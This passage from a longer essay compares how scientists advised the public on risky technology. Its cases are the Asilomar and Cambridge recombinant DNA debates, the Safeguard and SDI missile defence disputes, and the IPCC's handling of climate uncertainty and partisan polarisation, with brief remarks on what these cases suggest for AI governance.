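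Berg's other claims are weaker. He says the scientists finished their work before a lasting opposition could form, but Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with angry town meetings, bills in Congress and lawsuits to stop the research. Berg also says the scientists won the public's trust, but he cites only the praise they received at the time, not a survey. Historians have been less admiring. Yi summarises the criticism that the participants treated risk as purely technical and shut out people whom the technology might affect. J. Benjamin Hurlbut argued similarly in Science in January 2025, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, and that this model deserves suspicion.

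### The Cambridge hearings

The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say in recombinant DNA research, which they had not had at Asilomar. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work in the middle of the city, and a local newspaper published an exposé. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. It opened with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople and did not understand the abbreviations.

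The scientists were divided. The biochemist Mark Ptashne spoke for the Harvard delegation, while George Wald, a Nobel laureate at the same university, opposed the research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also voted to create a board to examine the evidence.

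The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents as members and explained why in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists and it would be hard to find informed ones who had not already made up their minds. Terry had faced the same problem with the smoking committee and had chosen scientists with no public position on smoking. The residents Sullivan chose included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a structural engineer, a social worker and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA before they were appointed.

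The board met twice a week through the autumn, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and staged public debates between the two sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Wald was still opposed, and that Vellucci tried to extend the ban by 90 days but got only 30. The council made the recommendations law in February. The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the city banned research that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, and that a five-member city committee would oversee the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that laboratory technicians also gained seats on the universities' own safety committees.

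Lay citizens who studied the evidence for months thus ended up close to the experts' position. This is only one case, and the NIH guidelines gave the board a ready-made answer to start from, but it counts against some scientists' fear that public debate would bring crippling restrictions or a ban. It also shows that the range of people involved is separate from the range of questions they consider, a distinction that the argument over Asilomar tends to blur. Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, an even narrower question than Berg had given his conference. The board could include ordinary residents and still reach a conclusion because it did not have to settle the future of genetic engineering.

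### The fiftieth anniversary and the comparison with AI

In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Unlike in 1975, the organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, and put weapons and public involvement on the programme. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told participants that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science and as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

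The participants could not agree on a joint statement and instead produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of them. Cobb, who took part, points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a vote could settle. This meeting's agenda was wider, but nobody debated human genetic engineering and there was little talk of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Cobb concludes that societies should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and he thinks that for AI this moment has passed.

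*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the case to AI more fully. They argue that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a longer process, and that negotiations in Cambridge and other cities did much to govern the field. They compare it with two other cases. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission, but Soviet physicists noticed the absence of such papers and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. American courts excluded evidence from the polygraph, the supposed lie detector, yet by 1983 employers were using it in more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from these cases that self-policing is not enough, that oversight must include people outside the research community and that reviews must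 be repeated.

The history supports all three conclusions, but the essay's evidence does not establish that public participation is "essential for building trust". Cambridge did become a centre of the biotechnology industry after passing its ordinance, but it also had Harvard and MIT. Its experience does show that local rules need not drive an industry away.

Asilomar would be harder to repeat for AI than it was to hold for recombinant DNA. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments, and Berg could gather many of the field's leading figures in one chapel. Most of them were academics who depended on public grants, so the NIH could make their agreement a condition of funding almost at once. Companies now build the most capable AI systems with private money, and no funder was ready to enforce the 2023 open letter that asked them to pause training. Biologists could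 also test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether people would keep control of an AI system more capable than they are.

The commercial stakes in 1975 were small by comparison, but they grew quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi finds little evidence that Stanford's patent helped to enforce safe practice, although the university had argued that it would.

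## Missile defence: expert testimony and the societies that judged it

The residents' board in Cambridge spent months hearing both sides on recombinant DNA. Seven years earlier, the US Senate had to decide whether to pay for Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles for destroying incoming Soviet warheads. This dispute was more technical, the Senate had less time, and almost every expert had already taken a side.

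The experts had been arguing about missile defence for a decade. Paul Doty, a biochemist who had advised the White House on arms control, gives the history in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972). In January 1967 President Johnson asked every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director whether a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would work, and all of them said no. That September the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a lighter system, Sentinel, to stop a hypothetical Chinese attack. The public took little notice until the army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. In March 1969 President Nixon regrouped essentially the same weapons to protect America's 1,000 Minuteman nuclear missiles in their underground silos, and called the new system Safeguard.

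Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, was Safeguard's leading supporter outside the government. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon research official, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky testified against it. Jerome Wiesner, once President Kennedy's science adviser, and the physicist Steven Weinberg attacked it in a book. Doty observed that supporters talked mostly about whether the Minuteman missiles were in danger, and opponents about whether Safeguard could protect them. In August the Senate backed Nixon by 51 votes to 50.

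### How many missiles would survive

Wohlstetter calculated that about 5% of the American missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s, and Rathjens calculated 25%. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, relied on an intelligence assessment that the Soviet Union could build a force of 500 large SS-9 missiles by 1975, each with three warheads. He said that possibly fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969).

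Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,500 warheads attack 1,000 silos, that 80% of the Soviet missiles work (an illustrative figure, not one from the hearings), and that a warhead that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo, as Wohlstetter assumed. Each warhead then has a 76% chance of succeeding (0.80 × 0.95). Half the silos face one warhead, and each has a 24% chance of surviving. The other half face two, and each has a 5.8% chance (0.24 × 0.24). On average, about 15% of the silos survive.

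Now suppose the Soviet commanders can tell at once which missiles have failed and retarget others to replace them, a tactic known as reprogramming. They have 1,200 working warheads, enough to put one on every silo and a second on 200 of them, and only 4% of the silos survive.

Accuracy matters as much. A standard formula gives the chance that an arriving warhead destroys a silo as 1 − 0.5^(r²), where r is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo, divided by the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. The chance is 95% when r is about 2.08. If that second distance grows by 36%, r falls to 1.52 and the chance falls to 80%.

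| Assumptions about 500 Soviet missiles | Silos surviving |
|---|---|
| Three warheads each, 80% of missiles work, 95% chance of destruction, failures replaced | 4% |
| The same, but failures not replaced | 15% |
| Failures not replaced, 80% chance of destruction | 24% |
| Failures not replaced, only 60% of missiles work | 31% |
| Failures not replaced, four warheads each | 6% |

Reasonable assumptions can therefore produce either man's answer. Rathjens used one-megaton warheads where Wohlstetter used five-megaton ones, left out reprogramming and made some small errors. Wohlstetter's defenders replied that reprogramming was not essential, because he had reached nearly the same result without it by giving each missile more of the smaller warheads. The last row of the table shows how that could happen. But Rathjens was right that nobody had evidence of a Soviet reprogramming system, and Doty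 adds that the Soviets would have needed extensive tests before relying on one.

The choice of 500 missiles mattered more than any of this. Doty argues that it made the best case for Safeguard, since plenty of Minutemen would have survived a much smaller attack without any defence, and a much larger one would have overwhelmed the system. The Soviet Union could have waited until it had more missiles. The United States also had nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, so senators could not have judged whether the country needed Safeguard from the Minuteman survival figure alone, even if it was correct.

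### Wohlstetter's complaint

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research, the use of mathematical analysis to help organisations make decisions, had grown out of military work in the Second World War. The society's council appointed a committee, which invited Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg to take part, but they refused.

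The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. In it, the committee called parts of the opponents' testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (Eggert, 1971). The journal later printed 19 letters about the report as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), in which two of the report's supporters, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, picked out its more serious findings. The committee had found that Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg counted the cost of the whole 12-site system as the cost of defending Minuteman missiles, although the system had other purposes. It had also found that Wiesner claimed, without justification, that he was using the Pentagon's official figure for a warhead's chance of destroying a silo and that Foster was not.

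The committee corrected Rathjens's calculation and praised Wohlstetter's. It also criticised the government for failing to address how easily an enemy could counter the system, but gave this less than two of the 63 pages it spent on the debate.

The report also proposed standards of conduct. Analysts should state their main assumptions, the alternatives they considered and the weaknesses in their data. They should test how far the results change when the assumptions do, say plainly what the study left out, and avoid personal attacks. These are good rules, and both sides in 1969 would have done better to follow them. But the society wrote them mainly for analysts working for a client. Under one rule, analysts were to report only to the sponsor unless the sponsor agreed otherwise, which is poor guidance for a scientist who thinks the Pentagon is misleading Congress.

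The standards attracted some official interest. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed the Pentagon's computer models and found that 49% of those sampled had never been tested for sensitivity to their assumptions. It recommended that the Pentagon adopt similar rules for reporting results. In March 1973 the Pentagon endorsed the principles but replied that its existing directives were adequate.

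### The case against the inquiry

Five of the council's 13 members objected that the society should not act as a court. None of the six people ORSA criticised was a member, but Wohlstetter was. Doty reports that Panofsky did not hear of the investigation until the report arrived. The committee wrote its standards after the testimony it was judging. In a letter to the Washington Post that the journal reprinted, three former government advisers, Kistiakowsky, Scoville and York, complained that Wohlstetter had suggested which issues to examine and that ORSA had cut those suggestions from the published version of his letter.

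The committee's burden of proof was also uneven. It let Wohlstetter assume reprogramming because the tactic was technically possible. Panofsky had argued that the Soviet Union could not realistically use submarine missiles to pin the Minutemen in their silos, but the committee said that anyone arguing this must show that every reasonable version of the attack would fail. It applied a similar rule to Safeguard itself. Supporters had to find one reasonable future in which the system was desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in all of them, a mismatch that would let the supporters of almost any weapon win.

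The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in his letter to the journal that the committee had also ignored an easily checked misstatement. Foster had told senators that he discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisers before the decision to build it. In fact, he brought it to them on 17 March 1969, three days after Nixon announced the decision.

The society's defenders had some good answers. Its editor, Hugh Miser, noted that everyone who was significantly criticised had received a draft four months before publication, with an offer to print a reply, and that nobody had shown the committee's important findings to be wrong. Paul Gottfried, a member, argued that scientists who rely on their professional reputations when testifying to Congress should expect their peers to check their work, since nobody reviews testimony or newspaper articles in advance.

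Political supporters of Safeguard quickly used the report. Senator Henry Jackson, its strongest backer in Congress, entered the analysis of the debate in the Congressional Record, and Donald Rumsfeld wrote from the White House that the society had "performed a magnificent service". The council had formally adopted only the standards, not the findings about individual witnesses, but few readers outside the society were likely to notice the difference. Doty found that, among the people he knew who understood the technical questions, supporters of missile defence favoured the report and opponents criticised it, with one exception.

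Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, objected that the society had treated guesses as science. He recalled that weapons in the Second World War were usually about a third as effective in battle as their designers had predicted. Without data from a nuclear war, he thought it pointless to argue over whether a survival calculation was off by 5% or 25%. He went a little too far, because a witness who misreads a graph still misinforms the Senate. But his objection does explain why correcting the calculations could not settle the dispute.

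A learned society can point out such errors without taking sides if it checks both sides equally and says how much each error changes the answer. ORSA could have printed the two sets of assumptions side by side. Judging the witnesses' professionalism during the dispute is much riskier, particularly when one side brought the complaint and the society has no established rules. ORSA became a party to the dispute, whatever its committee intended.

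Doty proposed that congressional committees hire a small, balanced panel of scientists at the start of each two-year Congress. The panel would help choose witnesses, question them and summarise what remained in dispute, and its members would stay out of public debate on the subject. This seems a better idea, because witnesses would have to explain their assumptions in time for legislators to use the answers. It would suit testimony on AI risk equally well. Its weakness is that someone would still have to decide what counts as a balanced panel.

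In January 1970, well before ORSA reported, a panel of White House science advisers privately judged Safeguard's components inferior to alternatives for defending Minuteman missiles, according to a memo by Lynn (1970), *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*. This judgement supported Safeguard's opponents on the question ORSA had largely set aside. The only Safeguard site completed, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

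### The physicists' study of 1987

In the next big dispute over missile defence, the American Physical Society (APS) judged the technology rather than the witnesses. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy missiles before they reached American soil, and his Strategic Defense Initiative soon divided physicists. The APS appointed a group to study directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group, and its members included a scientist from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory.

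The members had access to classified research but had to write an unclassified report, so the government had to clear the text. In March 1987 it sent back a version with so much removed that the group and its reviewers found it unacceptable, according to Physics Today (1987). Patel negotiated to have some of the material restored, and officials asked for a few more changes before releasing the report in April. The members had better information than outsiders, but the agency whose programme they were assessing had some control over what readers could see.

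The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987) concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work. It found that some of the technology had to improve a hundredfold and some by a factor of a million or more, but it did not claim that the weapons were impossible.

A separate committee under the physicist George Pake reviewed the report. When Pake sent it to the society's council, he noted that the government had changed its plans during the study (a second Physics Today article, 1987). For the near term, the government now favoured kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, and the study group had not been asked to examine those.

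The council then issued its own statement, saying that the Strategic Defense Initiative should not govern American security planning or arms control and opposing any early commitment to deployment. In comments kept with a copy of the report by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis (1987), the government's missile defence office objected that several members of the group had not been consulted and that the statement went well beyond the study. The complaint was fair, because the weapons closest to deployment were kinetic, and so the council had little support from its own study for opposing an early commitment.

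Keeping the two documents separate still helped, since a physicist could accept the findings about lasers and reject the advice about arms control. But some readers mistook the council's advice for a conclusion of the study. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the study itself drew misleading conclusions about the whole programme from directed-energy weapons alone.

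The technical argument went better than in 1971. It was about lasers, and nobody's professional standing depended on the outcome. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who was more optimistic about the weapons, challenged the study on ten points, and Bloembergen and Patel answered each one in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (1987).

### From boost-phase defence to Golden Dome

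The society has kept studying missile defence. In 2003 an APS group examined plans to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their engines are still burning. The group found that hitting them then would be virtually impossible in all but a few limited circumstances, and it made no policy recommendations, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003).

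*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), the society's latest work on the subject, has become part of the argument over Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. One proposal is to put interceptors in orbit. Because they circle the Earth, most are out of range at any given moment. As a rough illustration, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second for 150 seconds can reach targets up to 600 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about one 450th of the Earth's surface, so keeping one interceptor in range would take roughly 450 spread evenly around the globe, and stopping four missiles launched together would take about 1,800. Well-chosen orbits would lower these numbers, while gaps in coverage and failed interceptors would raise them.

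The 2025 group included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, but one of its co-chairs, Laura Grego, also works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The Union's own critique, *Golden Dome*, cites the study, and the study's chair, Frederick Lamb, drew on it in a 2026 seminar, *The Golden Dome Proposal*. Other specialists can check the physics, so none of this is a reason to doubt it. But a society that wants supporters of missile defence to trust its findings would do better to choose leaders whose employers are not campaigning on the issue.

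## Climate change: the IPCC and the split between American parties

Unlike the physicists who studied laser weapons, who delivered a single report, climate scientists have been reporting to governments since 1988, when two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC. Its members are governments, but scientists write its assessments. Each assessment cycle produces three main volumes, on the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it, and then a synthesis. The IPCC's rulebook requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", as Keating (2026) notes in a *Q&A* for Carbon Brief, a climate news site.

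### How governments and scientists write a report

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and governments then decide whether to commission the report and settle its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, but each volume's bureau, its elected scientific leaders, chooses among them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and for authors from both rich and developing countries.

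Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Each round normally lasts eight weeks. Two to four review editors per chapter check how the authors have dealt with the comments. Drafts of the fourth assessment, published in 2007, drew 90,000 comments, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010).

Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, until they reach consensus. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, without editing them, and the authors can reject wording in the summary that contradicts the chapters. Once delegates have approved every line, their governments can't easily disown the summary.

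The InterAcademy Council heard more complaints about this stage than about any other. The sessions often end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people who can work through the night. An author who works for a government may have to contradict that government in public. The pressure does not always make the summary more cautious. In 2007 the summary on the effects of warming emphasised harmful effects more than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to.

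Governments can also delay the IPCC's work. Some want all three volumes of the seventh assessment finished in time for a UN review of climate progress in 2028, while others say developing countries need longer to review them. Delegates failed six times in a row to agree on a timetable. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The United States, which had historically provided about 30% of the IPCC's voluntary funding, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. It had nominated no authors for this cycle, but 55 authors from American institutions are taking part through other channels, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal.

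### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence is a judgement, from very low to very high, of how good the evidence is and how far the research agrees.

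The 2013 physical science volume used both scales to describe how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

| Eventual warming | Likelihood term | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5 and 4.5°C | Likely | At least 66% | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely | At most 5% | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely | At most 10% | Medium |

The authors left up to a 34% chance that the answer lay outside the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, so these figures are not firm limits. They also left up to a 10% chance that it was more than 6°C, which would be catastrophic. "High confidence" means that they thought the evidence behind the range was strong and consistent; it is not a second percentage. They considered the evidence about the upper extreme weaker.

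The terms are easy to misread, partly because their meaning has changed. In the 2007 volume on the effects of warming, "high confidence" meant an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Future Earth complained in *Medium confusion* that the overlapping scales in a later volume still confused readers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* that people in 24 countries understood the likelihood terms better when the numbers appeared beside them, an easy improvement for any scientific body to copy.

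The guidance also lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2021 they called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, while giving a range for how much more warming to expect. Keeping those two questions separate is probably the most useful thing about the system, since people who doubt that humans have warmed the planet often point to uncertainty about future warming.

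### The crisis of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in Britain, where several IPCC authors worked. Critics called the affair Climategate and said the emails showed scientists distorting their data. In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was a fall after about 1960 in temperatures estimated from tree rings, although thermometers showed warming. On a graph for the cover of a UN report, Jones had replaced the later tree-ring estimates with thermometer readings.

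In July 2010, an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, found the scientists' honesty "not in doubt" but criticised "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" (Associated Press, 2010). The unit had been "unhelpful and defensive" in response to reasonable requests under freedom of information law (Times Higher Education, *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report*, 2010). The inquiry also judged Jones's graph misleading, because readers had no way of knowing about the substitution.

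Early in 2010 the IPCC had to admit an error in its 2007 volume on the effects of warming. The authors had called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Their source was a report by WWF, a conservation group. Yet in the next sentence they wrote that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

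Reviewers had noticed problems with the claim. "You just said it will disappear," one wrote beside the second figure, and the authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of it. After reading the draft summary, the Indian government called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked that it be either referenced or deleted. The claim did not appear in the final summary but stayed in the chapter.

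The existing reviewers had found the problem, so adding more would not have helped. Somebody needed to make the authors respond. The InterAcademy Council, a body run by national science academies, reached much the same conclusion after the UN and the IPCC asked it to investigate. Its committee judged the process successful overall but wanted review editors to use their authority. It also found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. It criticised IPCC leaders for responding slowly to errors and for appearing to support particular policies, warning that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility."

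By the end of 2011 the IPCC had adopted a procedure for correcting errors, revised its rules on unpublished sources and created an executive committee to act between sessions. It did not give that committee the independent outside members the reviewers had proposed. It also did not make the review editors fully independent. Under the 2013 procedures, a volume's bureau still selects them, and one of them is normally a bureau member.

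The scandal's effect on the public is hard to measure. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, found that Americans' belief in climate change and trust in scientists fell between 2008 and 2010, with trust falling mainly among conservatives and strong individualists. They attribute part of this to the emails. But Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports a June 2010 survey in which only about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the affair, and 71% of those could recall no details, which leaves about one American in ten who could recall any. The emails can't have persuaded many people directly, though they may have given conservative politicians and commentators new material.

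### When the parties moved apart

The parties began to divide over climate change well before the emails. In the 1980s they had largely agreed. President Reagan's administration helped to create the IPCC. Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. Senators of both parties also backed the UN climate treaty that the first President Bush submitted to them in 1992.

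As late as 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, according to *A Widening Gap* (2008) by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright. In 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Gallup has also asked about the cause of warming since 2001. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) and a poll by Research Co. (2026) asked similar questions.

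| Poll | Share who blame human activity: Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Research Co., April 2026 | 67% | 34% | 33 |

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the question. Nearly everyone Gallup polled chose between human pollution and natural changes, while the other two pollsters also let people answer that they were unsure or that warming was unproven. Gallup's figures are the best guide to change over time. The share of Republicans who blamed human pollution fell by 24 points and the share of Democrats rose by 18, so more than two-fifths of the widening came from Democrats moving closer to the scientists' view.

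Among Republicans in the Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten of those under 30 blamed human activity, against 8% of those aged 65 and over. The parties also differ on policy. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

### Four explanations

Jeffrey Heninger has made the most detailed argument that the split was avoidable. He wrote a history of it for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies AI. In his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the choices of particular people were decisive. Al Gore, who had taken classes from the climate scientist Roger Revelle, led congressional hearings on climate change in the 1980s. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Gore and other Democrats and neglected Republicans who were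 still receptive.

Democrats then proposed measures that were easy to attack. The energy tax that President Clinton proposed in 1993 covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon, but exempted favoured industries. Clinton abandoned it, and Republicans won the House of Representatives the next year. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions only in developed countries. Gore, by then vice president, flew to Kyoto and helped rescue a treaty that did this. Heninger argues that these failures gave fossil fuel companies their chance to influence the Republicans.

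This history gives good evidence that small-government ideology did not force Republicans to reject climate science, since Reagan held that ideology and supported environmental treaties. It gives weaker evidence that friendlier scientists could have kept the party's support once climate policy threatened oil and coal producers in states that Republicans represented. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* adds that Congress passed fewer major environmental laws after the 1980s. This is partly because Congress had already passed most of the basic ones. But Democrats passed the largest American climate law, in 2022, without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025.

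A second explanation is manufactured doubt. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks, some with industry money, began to publish large amounts of sceptical material in 1996 and 1997. This timing fits the start of the split, but the split kept growing long after the coalition disbanded in 2001. Cigarette companies had also spent decades manufacturing doubt, yet Americans never divided by party in this way over whether smoking causes cancer. Manufactured doubt therefore seems to split the public by party only when politicians are willing to adopt it.

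Journalists spread some of that doubt by trying to be fair. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. On a scientific question, equal space can make a small minority look like half the field, even though it is a sensible rule for reporting an election.

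Later studies found that false balance faded. Maxwell Boykoff's *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007) found that by 2005 American newspapers no longer departed significantly from the scientific consensus. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, judged 90% of nearly 5,000 articles from five countries between 2005 and 2019 to be accurate, though accuracy was lower in 2010 and in some conservative papers. The gap between American parties kept growing as newspaper coverage improved, so false balance can explain little of the later division.

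Party cues fit the timing better. Merkley and Stecula's polling analysis linked Republican scepticism to Democratic leaders' messages. For *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they also studied thousands of news stories. Coverage grew more partisan as climate change became more prominent. Democrats' messages were frequent and consistent, while Republicans' were rarer and, until late in the period, ambiguous. Surveys before and after the Kyoto debate show the same process over a few months. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the Clinton administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

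Some people may also deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by giving people a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers barely changed. This was a small online experiment, and agreeing with a forecast on a questionnaire doesn't show a lasting change of mind. But it suggests one reason why the disputes over the energy tax and Kyoto affected beliefs about the science.

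These explanations are compatible. The cost of the remedies and the industry's money gave Republican politicians reasons to oppose climate policy, and voters in both parties then learned from politicians which beliefs their side held. The evidence is strongest that voters learned from politicians. How much the industry contributed to Republican politicians' opposition is much less certain, because nobody has established whether the think tanks led Republicans in Congress or followed them.

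### What scientists could have done differently

The timing of the split suggests that outspoken scientists were not enough to cause it, though some critics blame scientists for becoming advocates and losing conservatives' trust. The obvious test case is James Hansen of NASA, who told a Senate committee in June 1988 that he was 99% certain that warming had begun. Many colleagues thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked him in public. Yet the Senate approved the climate treaty four years later, and in 1997 the two parties still held similar views on whether warming had begun.

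Other countries provide a second test, because their governments receive the same IPCC reports. *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) found that political ideology predicted scepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than in 24 other countries, and that the link was weak in most of them. British scientists were outspoken too, and the leaked emails came from a British university, yet Conservative and Labour politicians both supported the Climate Change Act of 2008. That agreement has since weakened, and in 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

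Advocacy by scientists therefore can't have been the main cause, although it may have somewhat worsened a division that politicians had started. The comparison with other countries weakens Heninger's narrower complaint about alliances with one party less, because American scientists may have had closer ties to one party than scientists elsewhere.

The clearest mistakes were ordinary ones. The East Anglia scientists should have answered reasonable requests for data, and the IPCC authors who wrote about glaciers should have checked their source when reviewers questioned it. This would have spared the IPCC a scandal, but it probably would not have prevented the party split, which was already wide by 2009. Scientists could also have spent more time with Republican legislators and conservative think tanks before 1996, while most of those think tanks had yet to take a public position on climate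 change. Nobody knows whether this would have worked, but it would have taken little effort to try.

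## Experiments on telling the public that scientists agree

Most people can remain unaware of how widely scientists accept human-caused warming even when the IPCC calls it "unequivocal". *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites an April 2014 survey in which only 12% of Americans put the level of agreement at 90% or more. Consensus messages are meant to correct this by telling the public what share of relevant scientists accept a finding. The standard example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

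### Where the 97% figure comes from

Several teams have reached figures near 97% by different methods. The best-known study is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming published between 1991 and 2011 and sorted them by whether they endorsed the view that humans are causing it. They found that 3,896 endorsed it, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position. Endorsements made up 97% of the 4,014 abstracts that took any position. When the papers' own authors rated 2,142 of them, the share was almost identical.

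In an earlier survey, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) asked more than 3,000 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. About 82% said yes. The often-quoted 97% comes from the most specialised group, 77 active climate researchers, of whom 75 said yes.

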